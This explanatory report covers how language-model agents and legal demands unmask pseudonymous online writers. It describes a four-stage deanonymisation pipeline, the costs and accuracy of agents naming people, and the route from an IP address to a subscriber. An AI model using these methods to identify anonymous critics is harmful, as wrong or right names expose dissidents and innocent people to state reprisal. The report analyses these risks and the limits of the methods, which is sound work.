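In February 2026 Lermen and colleagues automated that last step as well. Their method has four stages, which they call extract, search, reason and calibrate. For example, an invented account called Tidewatch criticises a regional water authority. Over four years its author mentions a cancelled ferry that made her late for work, a laboratory job she had before she moved to the coast, and weekends refereeing youth handball. She never gives her name, town or employer.

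In the extract stage, a language model reads the posts, ignores those that reveal nothing about the author, and writes a short profile of someone who, for example, commutes by ferry, used to work in a laboratory, referees youth handball and knows a lot about water treatment. It also summarises the public profiles of the candidates, who might be 50,000 named people on a professional networking site.

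The search stage compares Tidewatch with all 50,000 profiles. Software turns each profile into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. "Referees handball" and "youth sports official" therefore have similar embeddings, although they share no words. Comparing embeddings takes little compute but is imprecise, so the right woman might come seventh, behind six people who resemble Tidewatch in a general way.

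In the reason stage, a language model reads the closest candidates and picks the most likely one, or none. Six of the seven candidates here don't fit, because one works far inland, another was still at school when Tidewatch wrote about leaving the laboratory, and the other four have similar problems. The seventh fits every detail. A stronger, more expensive model then checks that match.

In the calibrate stage, the model gives the match a confidence score, and the pursuer acts on the match only if the score is above a threshold. Researchers can set the threshold by testing the method on accounts whose owners they already know, so that, for example, 90% or 99% of the matches above it are correct.

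The Netflix attack worked in much the same order. Netflix had already put the facts in a table. The attack searched it using a single score, and measured confidence in a match by how far the top record's score exceeded the runner-up's. It had no reasoning stage, so it failed whenever the right record ranked second.

### How often it found the right account

The researchers first tested a language model agent that searches the web for the person behind an account. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames, personal websites and similar giveaways. Working from this summary, the agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%. It gave no answer for almost all the others. Each profile cost $1 to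 $4 to process, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

The agent did worse on two smaller groups of Reddit users. It named 13 of 25 academics correctly and 5 wrongly. Of 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn pages to get advice on their CVs, it named 9 correctly and 1 wrongly. Many in the second group mostly discussed general software topics, which gave the agent little to search for.

*Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) reports a similar price for identifying people from a different kind of data, records of their movements. Its AI agents succeeded in 72% of the cases where the data pointed to only one person, at an average of 17 minutes and $2.24 per attempt.

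Lermen and colleagues then ran the four-stage method on larger groups with a fixed candidate pool. The table gives recall at two levels of precision. The older method is adapted from the Netflix attack.

| Test | Accounts sought | Candidate pool | Older method, 99% precision | New method, 99% precision | New method, 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
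| Film fans in different Reddit forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Earlier and later halves of a Reddit history | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

The LinkedIn test starts from a known person and looks for their account. At 99% precision, the method found about 445 of the 987 people (45.1%) and made four or five mistakes. Searching by embeddings alone found only 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from the reasoning stage. The 45.1% figure is uncertain because the paper's analysis of pool size gives 33.0% for the same precision and the same number of accounts (89,000).

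The film test is closest to the original Netflix attack. The researchers took people who had posted in 2024 in both Reddit's largest film forum and at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each person's posts in the largest forum and in the smaller ones as two separate accounts, and kept only opinions about films. At 90% precision, the method linked 3.1% of people who had discussed one film in both places, 8.4% of those with two to four, 23.2% of those with five to nine, and 48.1% of those with ten or more. Only 241 people were in the last group, and nearly half of all users had discussed just one film in both places.

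Two films identified people far more often in the Netflix attack, where they singled out 68% of subscribers, because the researchers took the details of both films from the record they were trying to find. The Reddit posts came from separate conversations. Someone might praise a film in one forum in March and mention it in passing in another in November, and the model had to guess a rating from the tone of each comment.

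For the third test, the researchers split Reddit users' histories in two, left out a year in the middle, and searched for the later half among 10,000 candidates. This imitates someone who abandons an account and returns under a new name. Each user had written at least 200 comments over three or more years. The researchers told the model to ignore traits such as sarcasm and swearing and to list lasting facts, such as a town, a profession or an unusual hobby. The links therefore rest mostly on what people said, and changing only their writing style would not have made them much harder to link.

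The confidence scores in this test came from a tournament in which a model compared pairs of proposed matches and picked the more plausible one in each. The tournament raised recall at 90% precision from 47.8% to 67.3%. It needs a large batch of accounts, so it would help someone searching a whole forum for critics but not someone pursuing a single blogger.

Matching gets harder as the pool of candidates grows, but only slowly. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Extending the trend gives about 45% for a million candidates, though nobody has tested a pool of that size.

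### The 68% in the headline

The paper's abstract gives the method's best result as 68% recall at 90% precision, without identifying the experiment. The only result in the paper that rounds to 68% is the 68.3% from the LinkedIn test with 1,000 candidates, and that figure drops to about 55% with the full pool of 89,000. The results for the web-searching agent (67%) and the split Reddit histories (67.3%) are close.

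The three tests involved different tasks: finding a known person's account in a small pool (LinkedIn), naming the person behind an account (the agent), and linking two halves of one account without naming anybody (Reddit). None of the results shows that a model can name two thirds of the people who post under pseudonyms. The agent's result comes closest, but all of its targets had published their own names.

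### Easier targets than most

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who have linked an account to their real name are probably easier to find than the average user. They may never have cared about anonymity and so may have written more freely about themselves. Removing the identifiers afterwards corrects for only part of this, because the summaries still contained universities and even the names of colleagues, which a careful dissident would leave out. The Reddit tests avoid the problem by using ordinary pseudonymous accounts, but they match two halves of one account, which are more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps apart.

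The researchers therefore expect recall to be lower in real use but the rate of wrong guesses to stay about the same, because they see no reason why a well-calibrated method should guess wrongly more often about an ordinary account than about one in their tests. Precision would still fall. If the agent faced 338 writers who were more careful, found a tenth as many of them and still made 25 mistakes, more than half of its answers would be wrong. In the tests with a fixed pool, the right account was also always in the pool, which a real pursuer can't count on.

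The models may also have recalled people's identities from their training data instead of inferring them. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) calls existing studies of AI authorship inference unreliable, partly because they don't clearly separate the test texts from the models' training data. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models were trained on Hacker News and Reddit, though not on LinkedIn. They argue that memory can't fully explain their results, because the results improved when the model reasoned for longer. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Desai and colleagues later found that extra reasoning also helps a model recognise writers it has learned only a little about.

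### People who expected to stay anonymous

In 2006 AOL, an internet provider, published its users' search histories with numbers in place of names. Ko and colleagues chose 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, leaving out any in which people had searched for their own names. For 10 of them, an agent with web access proposed a name that the researchers could support with public evidence. A random sample would give a far lower rate than this one in four, because the researchers had picked histories rich in clues.

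In the most studied case, from December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they use AI at work. The 125 scientists among them each described a recent research project. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used one model to pick out 24 scientists who seemed to discuss published work, and an agent to search the web for it. The agent found the work behind six of the interviews, at less than 50 cents and about four minutes each. A paper with several authors only narrows the search to a few people, but some interviewees described a thesis, which has a single author.

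Being named could have harmed these scientists. Some participants had criticised colleagues or doubted their own technical skills, and some had described uses of AI that might break their institutions' rules. Li wrote to Anthropic a day after the release, and the company replied that participants had consented to the publication of their transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the AI interviewer had assured the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

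Other teams have since tried to identify scientists from the same interviews. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the scientists and judged that it had named 9 correctly and 2 wrongly. Ko and colleagues identified 6, who may or may not be the same 6 that Li identified, since neither study published the names. All of these counts rest on the researchers' own judgement, because the dataset contains no names to check against.

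*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews in October. It accepted a match only if at least three of four runs named the same person, which left 43 people, or 3.4%. Some of these matches may still be wrong, since an agent can make the same mistake several times. The search also used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, so a stronger one might find more. The 3.4% is useful to compare with the 67% from Hacker News because it shows roughly what a cheap agent could do with one conversation per person, when the people hadn't been chosen for being easy to find.

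### Searching the web or remembering

Wen and Li had a language model write fictional interviews with 822 real people, so that the correct identities would be known. All of these people had hosted public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves. The interviews used facts from those pages but only hinted at direct identifiers, and the researchers then removed all personal names. The five best of 15 setups identified 47% to 48% of the people. For the six strongest setups that could search the web, 89% to 97% of the answers that a model marked as high-confidence were correct.

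Two of the five best setups used the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own machines, where no AI company can monitor or block the requests.

Wen and Li also measured how much of this success came from memory. Without web access, three open-weight models still named 15% to 28% of the people. With web access, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash searched for the right name before any result had mentioned it in nearly half of their successes, so the search only confirmed the name. Recognising a person and tracing them through details are therefore hard to separate, and an agent can do both in the same few minutes.

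For people the model didn't already recognise, the difficult part was finding the right web page. When the person's name appeared anywhere in the search results, the agents identified them 91% of the time, but even with the best setup the name appeared in only 53% of the interviews. The test also makes the search easier than usual, because every true clue in an interview came from a public page about the person, and people who invite strangers on Reddit to question them tend to have a public profile. Wen and Li warn against treating the results as an estimate for the whole population.

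The results varied widely by occupation. Averaged over all the setups, confident answers correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Wen and Li's explanation is that a professor's university, research field and publications are all on public record and together describe one person, whereas an actor shares a film credit with a large cast.

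## How often automated identification names the wrong person or nobody

Most of the tests described so far had a right answer to find. Someone trying to learn who runs a particular critical account can't be sure there is one, because the author may have no profile on the site they search and may never have published under a legal name. In that case the method should name nobody, and the more often it names somebody anyway, the less the pursuer can trust it.

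### When the author is not in the pool

Lermen and colleagues, who built the four-stage method, give a formula for precision that allows for missing authors:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

π is the base rate, the share of searched accounts whose author is in the candidate pool. Among those accounts, T (recall) is the share for which the method names the right person, and M is the share for which it names the wrong one. F is the share of the other accounts for which the method names anybody, and all of those names are wrong because their authors aren't in the pool. The top of the fraction counts the correct names and the bottom counts all names.

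Suppose somebody runs the method on a million accounts, with invented rates of 0.5 for T, 0.02 for M and 0.01 for F.

| Base rate (π) | Accounts whose author is in the pool | Right names | Wrong names, author in the pool | Wrong names, author not in the pool | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 96% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 9,900 | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 9,999 | 0.5% |

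The method performs equally well in all three rows, finding half of the people it could find. But a 1% error rate on nearly a million strangers produces about 10,000 wrong names, compared with only 50 right ones in the last row.

When the pursuer wants to identify only one account, the base rate is the chance that its author is in the pool, which the pursuer has to estimate before searching. A ministry that is sure a blogger works as a hydrologist, and has a list of the country's hydrologists, is close to the case in the first row. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the list includes the blogger, precision is still 92% at the same invented rates. Searching for one critic with good background knowledge is therefore fairly close to laboratory conditions, unlike running the same list against a whole platform.

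Errors also accumulate when the pursuer starts with a group of people instead of the account. Suppose an employer compares each of its 2,000 staff with an anonymous blog that criticises it, using a check that wrongly flags 1% of innocent people and catches the real author only half the time. The check will flag about 20 innocent people. The employer might still find the list useful, since 20 people are easier to investigate than 2,000.

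Real values of F are scarce. Only one of Lermen and colleagues' tests, on split Reddit histories, included accounts with no match. All 338 Hacker News users their web-searching agent tried to name had LinkedIn pages, so this test can't show how often the agent would name somebody when the author had left no trace.

### One match in 10,000

Lermen and colleagues report that even when only one searched account in 10,000 has a match, their method finds at least 9% of the people who could be found, at 90% precision. Their experiment is too small to support this claim. If it were true, a government could search an entire platform for a handful of critics, and about nine in ten of the names it got would be correct.

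At that base rate, 100 in a million accounts have a match, and the method would find nine of them. To keep precision at 90%, it could give only one wrong name across the million accounts, so F would have to be about one in a million.

The researchers estimated F from 5,000 accounts without a match. If the method had named somebody for just one of those, F would be one in 5,000, or 200 times too high, and precision would be about 4%. The reported result is therefore possible only at a confidence threshold where the method named nobody for any of the 5,000. Making no errors in 5,000 tries is good, but a method with a true error rate of 0.06% would do the same about one time in 20. At that error rate, searching a million accounts would return about 600 wrong names along with the nine right ones, a precision of 1.5%.

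Recall levelled off at around 9% as matches became rarer because, once the estimate of F is zero, π cancels out of the formula and precision equals T / (T + M) at any base rate. Recall would level off the same way whether the true error rate was one in a million or one in 2,000. Showing that the rate is as low as one in a million would require testing roughly three million unmatched accounts and finding no errors.

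The paper gives other reasons for caution. In its appendix, the similarity score from the search stage barely separates accounts that have a match from those that don't. The researchers did not use the tournament, which was the best way of judging confidence in the Reddit test, for the 9% figure because rerunning it for each base rate would have cost too much. They offer their broader conclusion, that the method works where almost nobody can be identified, as a conjecture.

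The result is more useful when somebody has already narrowed the search. If one account in ten had a match, the pessimistic error rate of 0.06% would add only 540 wrong names to 9,000 right ones. A pursuer could get much closer to that proportion by first picking out accounts that discuss, say, one city's water supply, and then looking for their owners among people who work on that supply.

### Confident mistakes

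A model that names authors from memory has no explicit pool of candidates, but it has the same problem when it has never learned anything about the writer. Desai and colleagues asked models to name the author of a single text and to give their best answer even when unsure, and the models nearly always named someone. Claude Fable 5.2 named no author for 6.9% of the texts, and Opus 5.5 for 6.0%. Fable 5.2 declined in writing or answered "anonymous" 162 times, and 50 of those responses mentioned privacy or the risk of a wrong attribution.

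Most of the names were wrong, so the method's usefulness depends on the confidence level given with each one. Fable 5.2's confidence levels tend to be too low. They averaged 17% on the public texts, where 27% of its answers were correct. About a quarter of its answers had a confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those were correct. That quarter seems to contain roughly four fifths of all its correct answers, so a pursuer could ignore the rest and lose little.

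Only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more. At that rate, a million texts of the same mix would produce 3,000 confident false attributions. The number of people affected could be smaller, since one prolific writer could account for many of the texts and the model could name the same innocent person repeatedly. Many of the test's texts came from published researchers and busy Reddit users. A search of a whole platform would include far more people the model doesn't know, and the error rate among them could be higher or lower.

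The rate of very confident mistakes varied widely by model. It was 0.4% for Opus 5.5, 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's model had the highest average confidence of the five and did worst at the task. It gave about as many very confident wrong answers as right answers of any confidence. Someone who runs a model like this privately, to keep the search out of an AI company's logs, gets a much less reliable list of names than an Anthropic customer would. Other downloadable models did much better in Wen and Li's tests on fictional interviews, but those tests allowed web searches.

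Asking the same question several times helps only to a limited extent. Fable 5.2 gave the same answer in all five runs for 32.6% of the Reddit comments. That answer was right for 25% of the comments and wrong for about 7.6%, so roughly one unanimous answer in four was wrong. The five runs are not independent, because they all rely on what the same model has learned about who writes about what.

### Who is hard to name

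As the familiarity ratings showed, people with little writing under a known name are the hardest for a model to recognise. AI-written prose also hides its author's style almost completely, but it protects someone who keeps posting less than this suggests, because any facts about their town, job or hobbies remain in the text and the four-stage method relies mostly on those.

Nobody knows how often these methods identify careful writers, because researchers can check a method's accuracy only on texts whose authors they know. A dissident who never mentions their town or job is probably much harder to identify than the people tested so far, but no study has measured how much harder.

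There is also little evidence on political writing or on languages other than English. Neither Desai and colleagues nor Lermen and colleagues used a test set made up of political writing or one chosen to represent another language.

A model trained on less Burmese or Amharic than English has probably learned about fewer of the people who write in those languages, which would lower recall. But a smaller language also has fewer possible authors, so the same clues leave fewer candidates. Political writers in one movement share slogans, arguments and favourite examples, so a model might easily identify the movement but name the wrong member. This seems to have happened on a small scale when Kelsey Piper tested Claude on a friend's messages and it attributed them to Piper or to others in the same chat group.

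### Vitalik Buterin's unsigned document

In 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, responded to claims that AI text analysis would make online anonymity untenable by challenging people to find a document he said he had published under another name this decade. He described it as of medium importance to Ethereum and estimated that 200 to 2,000 Ethereum documents were at least as important. He said he had no idea how hard the task would be.

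Somebody used AI to find the document, which Buterin had written in 2024 and disguised. Buterin confirmed the answer and explained his method. He had drafted the text in Chinese, translated it into English with Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model running on his own machine, and corrected the translation by hand. By his account, the winner's AI relied on his intellectual habits and his way of explaining mathematics and algorithms, which the disguise did not hide because it "only covered prose".

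This is strong evidence that rewording a technical text may not hide a well-known author. It supports the suspicion that what models pick up as a writer's manner includes much besides word choice, since that manner survived even a change of language.

The contest is much weaker evidence about the risk to an unknown critic. The searchers knew who the author was and that the document existed, so the base rate was 100%. They had to pick one text from perhaps a few thousand, all in one specialised field, and they had a great deal of the author's signed work to compare it with. Buterin's announcement of the winner doesn't give the number of wrong documents people proposed first, so the contest provides no estimate of precision.

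Buterin could also confirm the contest's correct answer. Until he did, the winning entry was a plausible, reasoned guess, and a wrong entry could have looked much the same. A blogger in hiding will either refuse to comment on a guess or deny it and not be believed.

### The search for Satoshi Nakamoto

The hunt for the creator of Bitcoin shows what happens when nobody can confirm whether an identification is right. Satoshi Nakamoto is the pseudonym of the person or group who published the design of the digital currency in 2008. According to *无人知晓真面目的比特币创始人* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, Satoshi may hold about 1.1 million bitcoins, worth some $139 billion at the 2025 peak, and almost none of them have ever moved. Journalists, researchers and hobbyists have had good reason to look for the owner, and plenty of text to work with.

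Studies of Satoshi's writing style have reached different conclusions. One put Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist who claimed to be Satoshi, near the top of its ranking. In 2024 the High Court in London found that Wright had forged documents on a large scale and ruled that he was not Satoshi.

A study that ranks a list of suspects will put somebody first even if the real author is not on the list. A method that always answers has an F of 1, and its precision can then be no higher than the chance that the list includes the author. For the *Federalist* essays that chance was close to 100%, since historians had narrowed the question to Hamilton and Madison. For Satoshi it is unknown. The people usually suspected come from the cypherpunks, a loose community of privacy activists and cryptographers, and Satoshi may never have belonged to it. Huxiu points out that the cypherpunks had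 imagined tools for disguising writing style long before Satoshi's messages, so the style of those messages may not be natural.

Adding AI to the search for Satoshi Nakamoto has not settled who Satoshi is. *The Ghost in the Crypto Machine* (Bordoloi, 2026) discusses an AI-assisted press investigation whose author concluded that Satoshi had been "hiding in plain sight". Bordoloi admires the use of AI but accepts that the result might be inconclusive. Months later, in December, Huxiu still described the question as open and every proposed answer as resting on circumstantial evidence. A denial from the person named can't settle the question, because the real Satoshi, after hiding for so long, would presumably deny it too.

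Other kinds of evidence can at least count against a suspect. Hal Finney, a cryptographer who received the first bitcoin payment, had the right skills to be Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, but Satoshi was sending emails while Finney was running a race.

Satoshi could once have ended the argument by signing a new message with one of the private keys, the secret codes that control the early coins, but even this proof may not stay reliable. Google researchers estimated in March 2026 that breaking Bitcoin's cryptography would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, about a twentieth of earlier estimates. The public keys for many of Satoshi's early coins are visible, so anyone with a powerful enough quantum computer could work out the private keys and sign as Satoshi.

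### Acting on a weak match

Whether a match is good enough depends on what the pursuer loses by being wrong. A court that would rather let ten guilty people go than convict one innocent person should be about 91% sure before it convicts. By the same arithmetic, a police force that thinks missing a real critic is nine times worse than questioning an innocent person would act on any match with more than a 10% chance of being right. These weights are invented, but the second set is a fair guess at the priorities of a state that jails people for blog posts. Its officers are unlikely to be punished for a mistaken arrest, and may well be punished for failing to find the author of a banned blog.

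Police can also treat the match as a lead and check it by other means, such as searching the suspect's home and phone. In the second row of the table, where a third of the names are right, they would search two innocent people for each critic they found. That is a manageable amount of extra work for the police, but the people searched may face interrogation, confiscated devices and questions to their employer, even if the police clear them. In a country where private messages can be criminal evidence, a search that disproves the original suspicion could still turn up something to prosecute.

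People wrongly named have little evidence to clear themselves, and few have an alibi like Finney, who was running a race while the author was sending emails. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, the models listed evidence for wrong names as well as right ones. An official who already suspects someone might find such a list persuasive, particularly if its statements about the suspect's job and opinions are all true. Models could also tend to wrongly name people the authorities are already watching, because a model that can't identify the real author may name a better-known writer with similar views.

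Secrecy makes wrong identifications hard to correct. The judgment against Ruan Xiaohuan did not name a blog. The evidence that he wrote the blog Program Think is strong, but a court that withholds the blog's name could convict the wrong person without the public having a chance to notice that someone else wrote it.

If police arrest the wrong person as the author of a blog, the best evidence of the mistake would be a new post published while that person is in custody. But the real author may hear about the arrest and stop writing out of fear. The blog then goes silent on the day of the arrest, which makes the wrong match look correct.

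## Losing anonymity through legal demands and identity checks

A government can often identify a pseudonymous writer without analysing the text, because the company that hosts the account usually holds records that may lead to a person. An investigator who follows these records starts from the account itself and doesn't need a list of candidates, which might omit the writer. The resulting name is far more likely to be right than one inferred from the text. The writer's safety then depends on what the company collected and what it takes to make the company hand it over.

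### From an account to a name

In February 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security demanded that Reddit identify a user who had commented on a post about an immigration officer in Minnesota. The department's *Summons To Appear and/or Produce Records* (2026) covered the user's name, postal and email addresses, phone numbers, device identifiers and the date the account opened. It also covered any credit card or bank account the user had paid with, and the IP addresses from which the user had connected and posted between 1 January and 18 February.

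If the user gave Reddit a real name or a card number, that one demand is enough to identify them. If Reddit has only a throwaway email address, investigators can work from the internet (IP) addresses the user connected from. An IP address identifies a connection at a given moment, and public registers show which internet provider each block of addresses belongs to. Investigators then send that provider a second demand, asking which customer had the address at, say, 9.14 p.m. on 3 February. They specify the time because providers reassign addresses. Many mobile networks also put many customers behind one address, and may need the port number as well to tell them apart.

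The provider looks up the connection in its logs and finds the customer's name and street address. The customer is whoever pays for the line, which could be the writer's parent, landlord or employer. Investigators can narrow down who wrote the post by comparing posting times with who was at home, or by seizing devices. If the writer used a relay network such as Tor, the IP address does not lead to their connection, which would have to be traced by other means.

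EFF points out that a subpoena (a demand for records or testimony) can obtain only basic subscriber details, not the content of private communications. This limit does little to protect a pseudonymous political writer, because the posts are already public and only the writer's name is unknown.

### Who signs the demand

American investigators have several kinds of demand to choose from, and they differ mainly in whether a judge sees them first.

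| | Search warrant | Grand jury subpoena | Administrative subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | A judge | A prosecutor | An official of the agency that wants the records |
| What the government must show a judge beforehand | Probable cause | Nothing | Nothing |
| If the company refuses | The court can punish it | Civil and criminal penalties, unless a judge cancels the subpoena | The agency has to give up or ask a court to enforce it |

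A grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, but prosecutors usually request its subpoenas on their own initiative. These subpoenas are hard to challenge. According to Just Security, a US law and policy journal, courts have presumed them reasonable since a 1991 Supreme Court decision, and a challenger has to prove there is "no reasonable possibility" that the records are relevant to the investigation.

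An administrative subpoena is legally much weaker, because a company can ignore it until a court orders it to comply. But Natanson and Cox (2026) report in *Homeland Security use of secretive legal weapon draws congressional scrutiny* that one can take minutes to write and that mid-level DHS officials can approve it.

The summons to Reddit was of this kind. An acting special agent in charge issued it under a customs law, section 1509 of title 19 of the US Code. The form lists the usual purposes of these summonses, such as checking import entries and working out who owes duties, taxes or fines. A comment on Reddit has no obvious connection to any of them. EFF, which is suing DHS for its records on the practice, wrote in its complaint that no court had upheld this use of the customs law. The form also asked, but did not require, Reddit to keep the summons secret indefinitely.

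### Unmasking in a private lawsuit

Companies and individuals can also try to identify a pseudonymous critic by suing an unnamed "John Doe" for defamation and asking the court to make the platform reveal who he is. The lawsuit may be worth bringing just to learn the name, since an employer can then drop the case and fire the employee who wrote the post.

American courts have developed tests to stop this, and the best known comes from *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3*, which a New Jersey appeals court decided in 2001. Dendrite, a software company, wanted the identity of people who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. Under the court's test, a plaintiff must:

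1. try to notify the anonymous writer, for instance by posting on the same board, and leave time for a response;
2. identify the exact statements that it says are unlawful;
3. state a legal claim that would survive a motion to dismiss;
4. produce evidence for each element of that claim.

If the plaintiff meets all four requirements, the judge weighs the writer's right to speak anonymously against the strength of the case and the need for the name. Dendrite failed at the evidence stage because it couldn't show that the posts had harmed it. Delaware's highest court adopted a shorter version, without the final weighing, in *Doe v. Cahill* in 2005. Other states have chosen between the two or written their own.

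This kind of test gives a writer a good deal of protection against a private plaintiff with a weak case, if the writer hears about the lawsuit and can find a lawyer. It gives much less against a prosecutor. In 2017 a federal appeals court refused to apply such a test when a grand jury wanted the names of people who had reviewed their employer on the website Glassdoor, and asked only whether the investigation was in bad faith. A prosecutor can therefore get a name in order to look for evidence, without first having to produce evidence as a private company must.

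### The demands about critics of immigration enforcement

Since early 2025, DHS has used its powers to seek the identities of people who criticise or track Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Nobody has published a count of these demands. New York Times reporters Frenkel and Isaac (2026) put the number at "hundreds" over the preceding months, citing four unnamed government officials and tech employees. The ACLU represents the people challenging the demands, but its Washington branch, the ACLU of DC (2026), gives the same rough figure for the past year in *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online*.

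According to *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government* (Whittaker, 2026), DHS has issued more than 185,000 subpoenas without judicial oversight since January 2025, a figure that Wired found in a court filing. The total covers subpoenas for every purpose, and most of them probably have nothing to do with speech. Reddit seems to be the only company that reports DHS subpoenas separately. It received 21 in the second half of 2025, and three of them sought data on 11 users whose posts criticised ICE. Reddit described most of the others as routine.

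The rise itself looks real. Gizmodo's *ICE Used Shady Subpoena to Get Data from Elementary Schools, Abortion Clinics* reported 172,679 customs summonses over an earlier six-year period, a figure that also came from Wired. If the two counts cover the same kind of document, DHS passed that number in less than two years.

EFF keeps a list of the known demands to technology companies. By August 2026 it had 15 entries, some covering several accounts. In ten of them the government withdrew the demand, usually after a user went to court or the company objected. In three the company handed over data: Google on a student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest, PayPal and Venmo on a racial justice organisation in Minnesota, and T-Mobile on a Minnesota journalist and others. T-Mobile did so on the day the summons was issued. Of the other two demands, one was still in court and Google had objected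 to the other.

The 10 withdrawals out of 15 probably make the system look safer than it is. A demand usually becomes public because the user was notified and fought it, or because the company chose to report it, so a list like this omits cases where the company complied without telling anyone. Frenkel and Isaac's government sources said that Google, Meta and Reddit had all complied with some of the requests.

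One of the withdrawn demands concerned a pair of Facebook and Instagram accounts, with about 10,000 followers, that posted sightings of ICE agents in Montgomery County, Pennsylvania. DHS asked Meta for the owner's details on 11 September 2025. Eight days later Meta privately replied that the agency lacked legal authority for the request, according to records EFF obtained. Yet when Meta notified the owner on 3 October, it said it would hand over the information unless it received proof of a court challenge within ten days. The ACLU filed a challenge. At a hearing on 14 January the government argued that DHS may investigate threats to its officers and anything that impedes them. It withdrew the subpoena two days later.

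So even a company that thought the demand was unlawful left the user to stop it. Withdrawing a subpoena also suits the government, because it avoids a ruling that could forbid later ones. Steve Loney, an ACLU lawyer in the case, told Frenkel and Isaac that the pressure falls on the private individual to go to court. A company can go to court instead, as Twitter did in 2017 when it sued over a DHS demand to identify an account critical of immigration policy. DHS dropped the demand the next day.

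A subpoena can frighten someone even if it never produces any data. Natanson and Cox describe a 67-year-old retiree, identified only as Jon, who emailed a DHS prosecutor asking for mercy for an Afghan asylum seeker. Five hours and one minute later, Google notified him that DHS wanted information about his account. He had seven days to file a motion in federal court, and Google offered no guidance on how to get a copy of the subpoena. Two investigators came to his house the following month. Google hadn't given DHS anything, so the investigators presumably found him some other way. DHS withdrew the subpoena in February 2026, after the ACLU challenged it.

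### From summonses to grand juries

After these setbacks, the government began to use grand juries. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* found at least two cases in which officials dropped a summons when challenged and prosecutors then obtained a grand jury subpoena. In the case of the Reddit user from February, DHS withdrew its summons on 27 March, and a prosecutor then subpoenaed much of the same information. The user challenged the subpoena too, and the case is now under seal in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Trujillo's *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (2026).

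A grand jury subpoena can still fail. Reddit resisted four of them in the first half of 2026, arguing that the users' speech about ICE appeared to be constitutionally protected. Prosecutors withdrew some and didn't pursue the rest.

The largest challenge so far is *Bluesky Poster 1 v. Pirro*, a class action that the ACLU filed in Washington on 16 November 2026 for four unnamed users of Bluesky, Instagram and X. It concerns an inquiry that prosecutors apparently call "Investigation 18". The ACLU's filings identify 35 grand jury subpoenas and suggest that there are many more. The ACLU alleges that the investigation exists to gather intelligence on dissenters and retaliate against them, bad faith that might persuade a judge to step in.

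The government denies the allegation in a statement quoted by Robinson (2026), in *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury*, which calls it "categorically FALSE" and says ICE is investigating credible threats to its staff. Some of the posts lend this argument slight support. One plaintiff wrote "Burn ICE to the ground" after a shooting involving the agency, and an X user in a separate case had posted an ICE officer's address, which was already public. Other posts don't support it, such as those on X by another plaintiff, a college student, that included an expletive aimed at DHS, ICE and the president.

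No judge has yet ruled on the class action. The government's written reply is due on 14 December, and the court will hear arguments on a temporary halt to the investigation on 6 January, according to an Associated Press report in the Free Speech Center's *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026).

### How often companies comply

Large platforms publish transparency reports that count government demands and the platforms' responses. In the second half of 2024, Reddit received 692 requests from US authorities and disclosed at least some data in 592 cases (86%), as CyberInsider reported. In the first half of 2025, it received 1,179 requests from all countries and disclosed data in 82% of cases, according to The Next Web's *A grand jury is trying to force Reddit to unmask a user*.

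Reddit is much smaller than Google and Meta. In the first half of 2025, Google received 28,622 subpoenas in the US, 15% more than in the previous six months, and Meta received 14,520. Neither company reports how many of these an agency signed on its own.

These rates are much higher than the share of ICE critics known to have been exposed. Both can be accurate because most requests concern ordinary crimes such as fraud or threats, where a company has little reason to object. The figures suggest that platforms comply by default, and that refusal depends on someone at the company noticing that a request is about politics.

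It also depends on notice, because users can't contest a demand they haven't heard of. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Snap told Natanson and Cox that they alert users to administrative subpoenas unless they are prevented from doing so. T-Mobile and TikTok do so when the law requires it. Verizon and AT&T wouldn't say, and X didn't answer. The telephone companies matter because an investigator with only an IP address or a phone number has to get the name from one of them.

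### Rules that collect the name in advance

All these demands fail if no company has a record that leads to the writer. Many governments prevent this by requiring companies to identify people before they can post, or before they can get online at all.

| Rule | What it stores | Who holds it | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's real-name registration | Phone or ID number behind each account | Platforms and phone companies | Police and regulators, on request |
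| China's online identity scheme | ID document and face scan, tied to a code | A state platform | The police ministry |
| SIM registration | Name and ID number, in some countries fingerprints or a face scan | Phone companies, sometimes a state database | Police, by request or directly |
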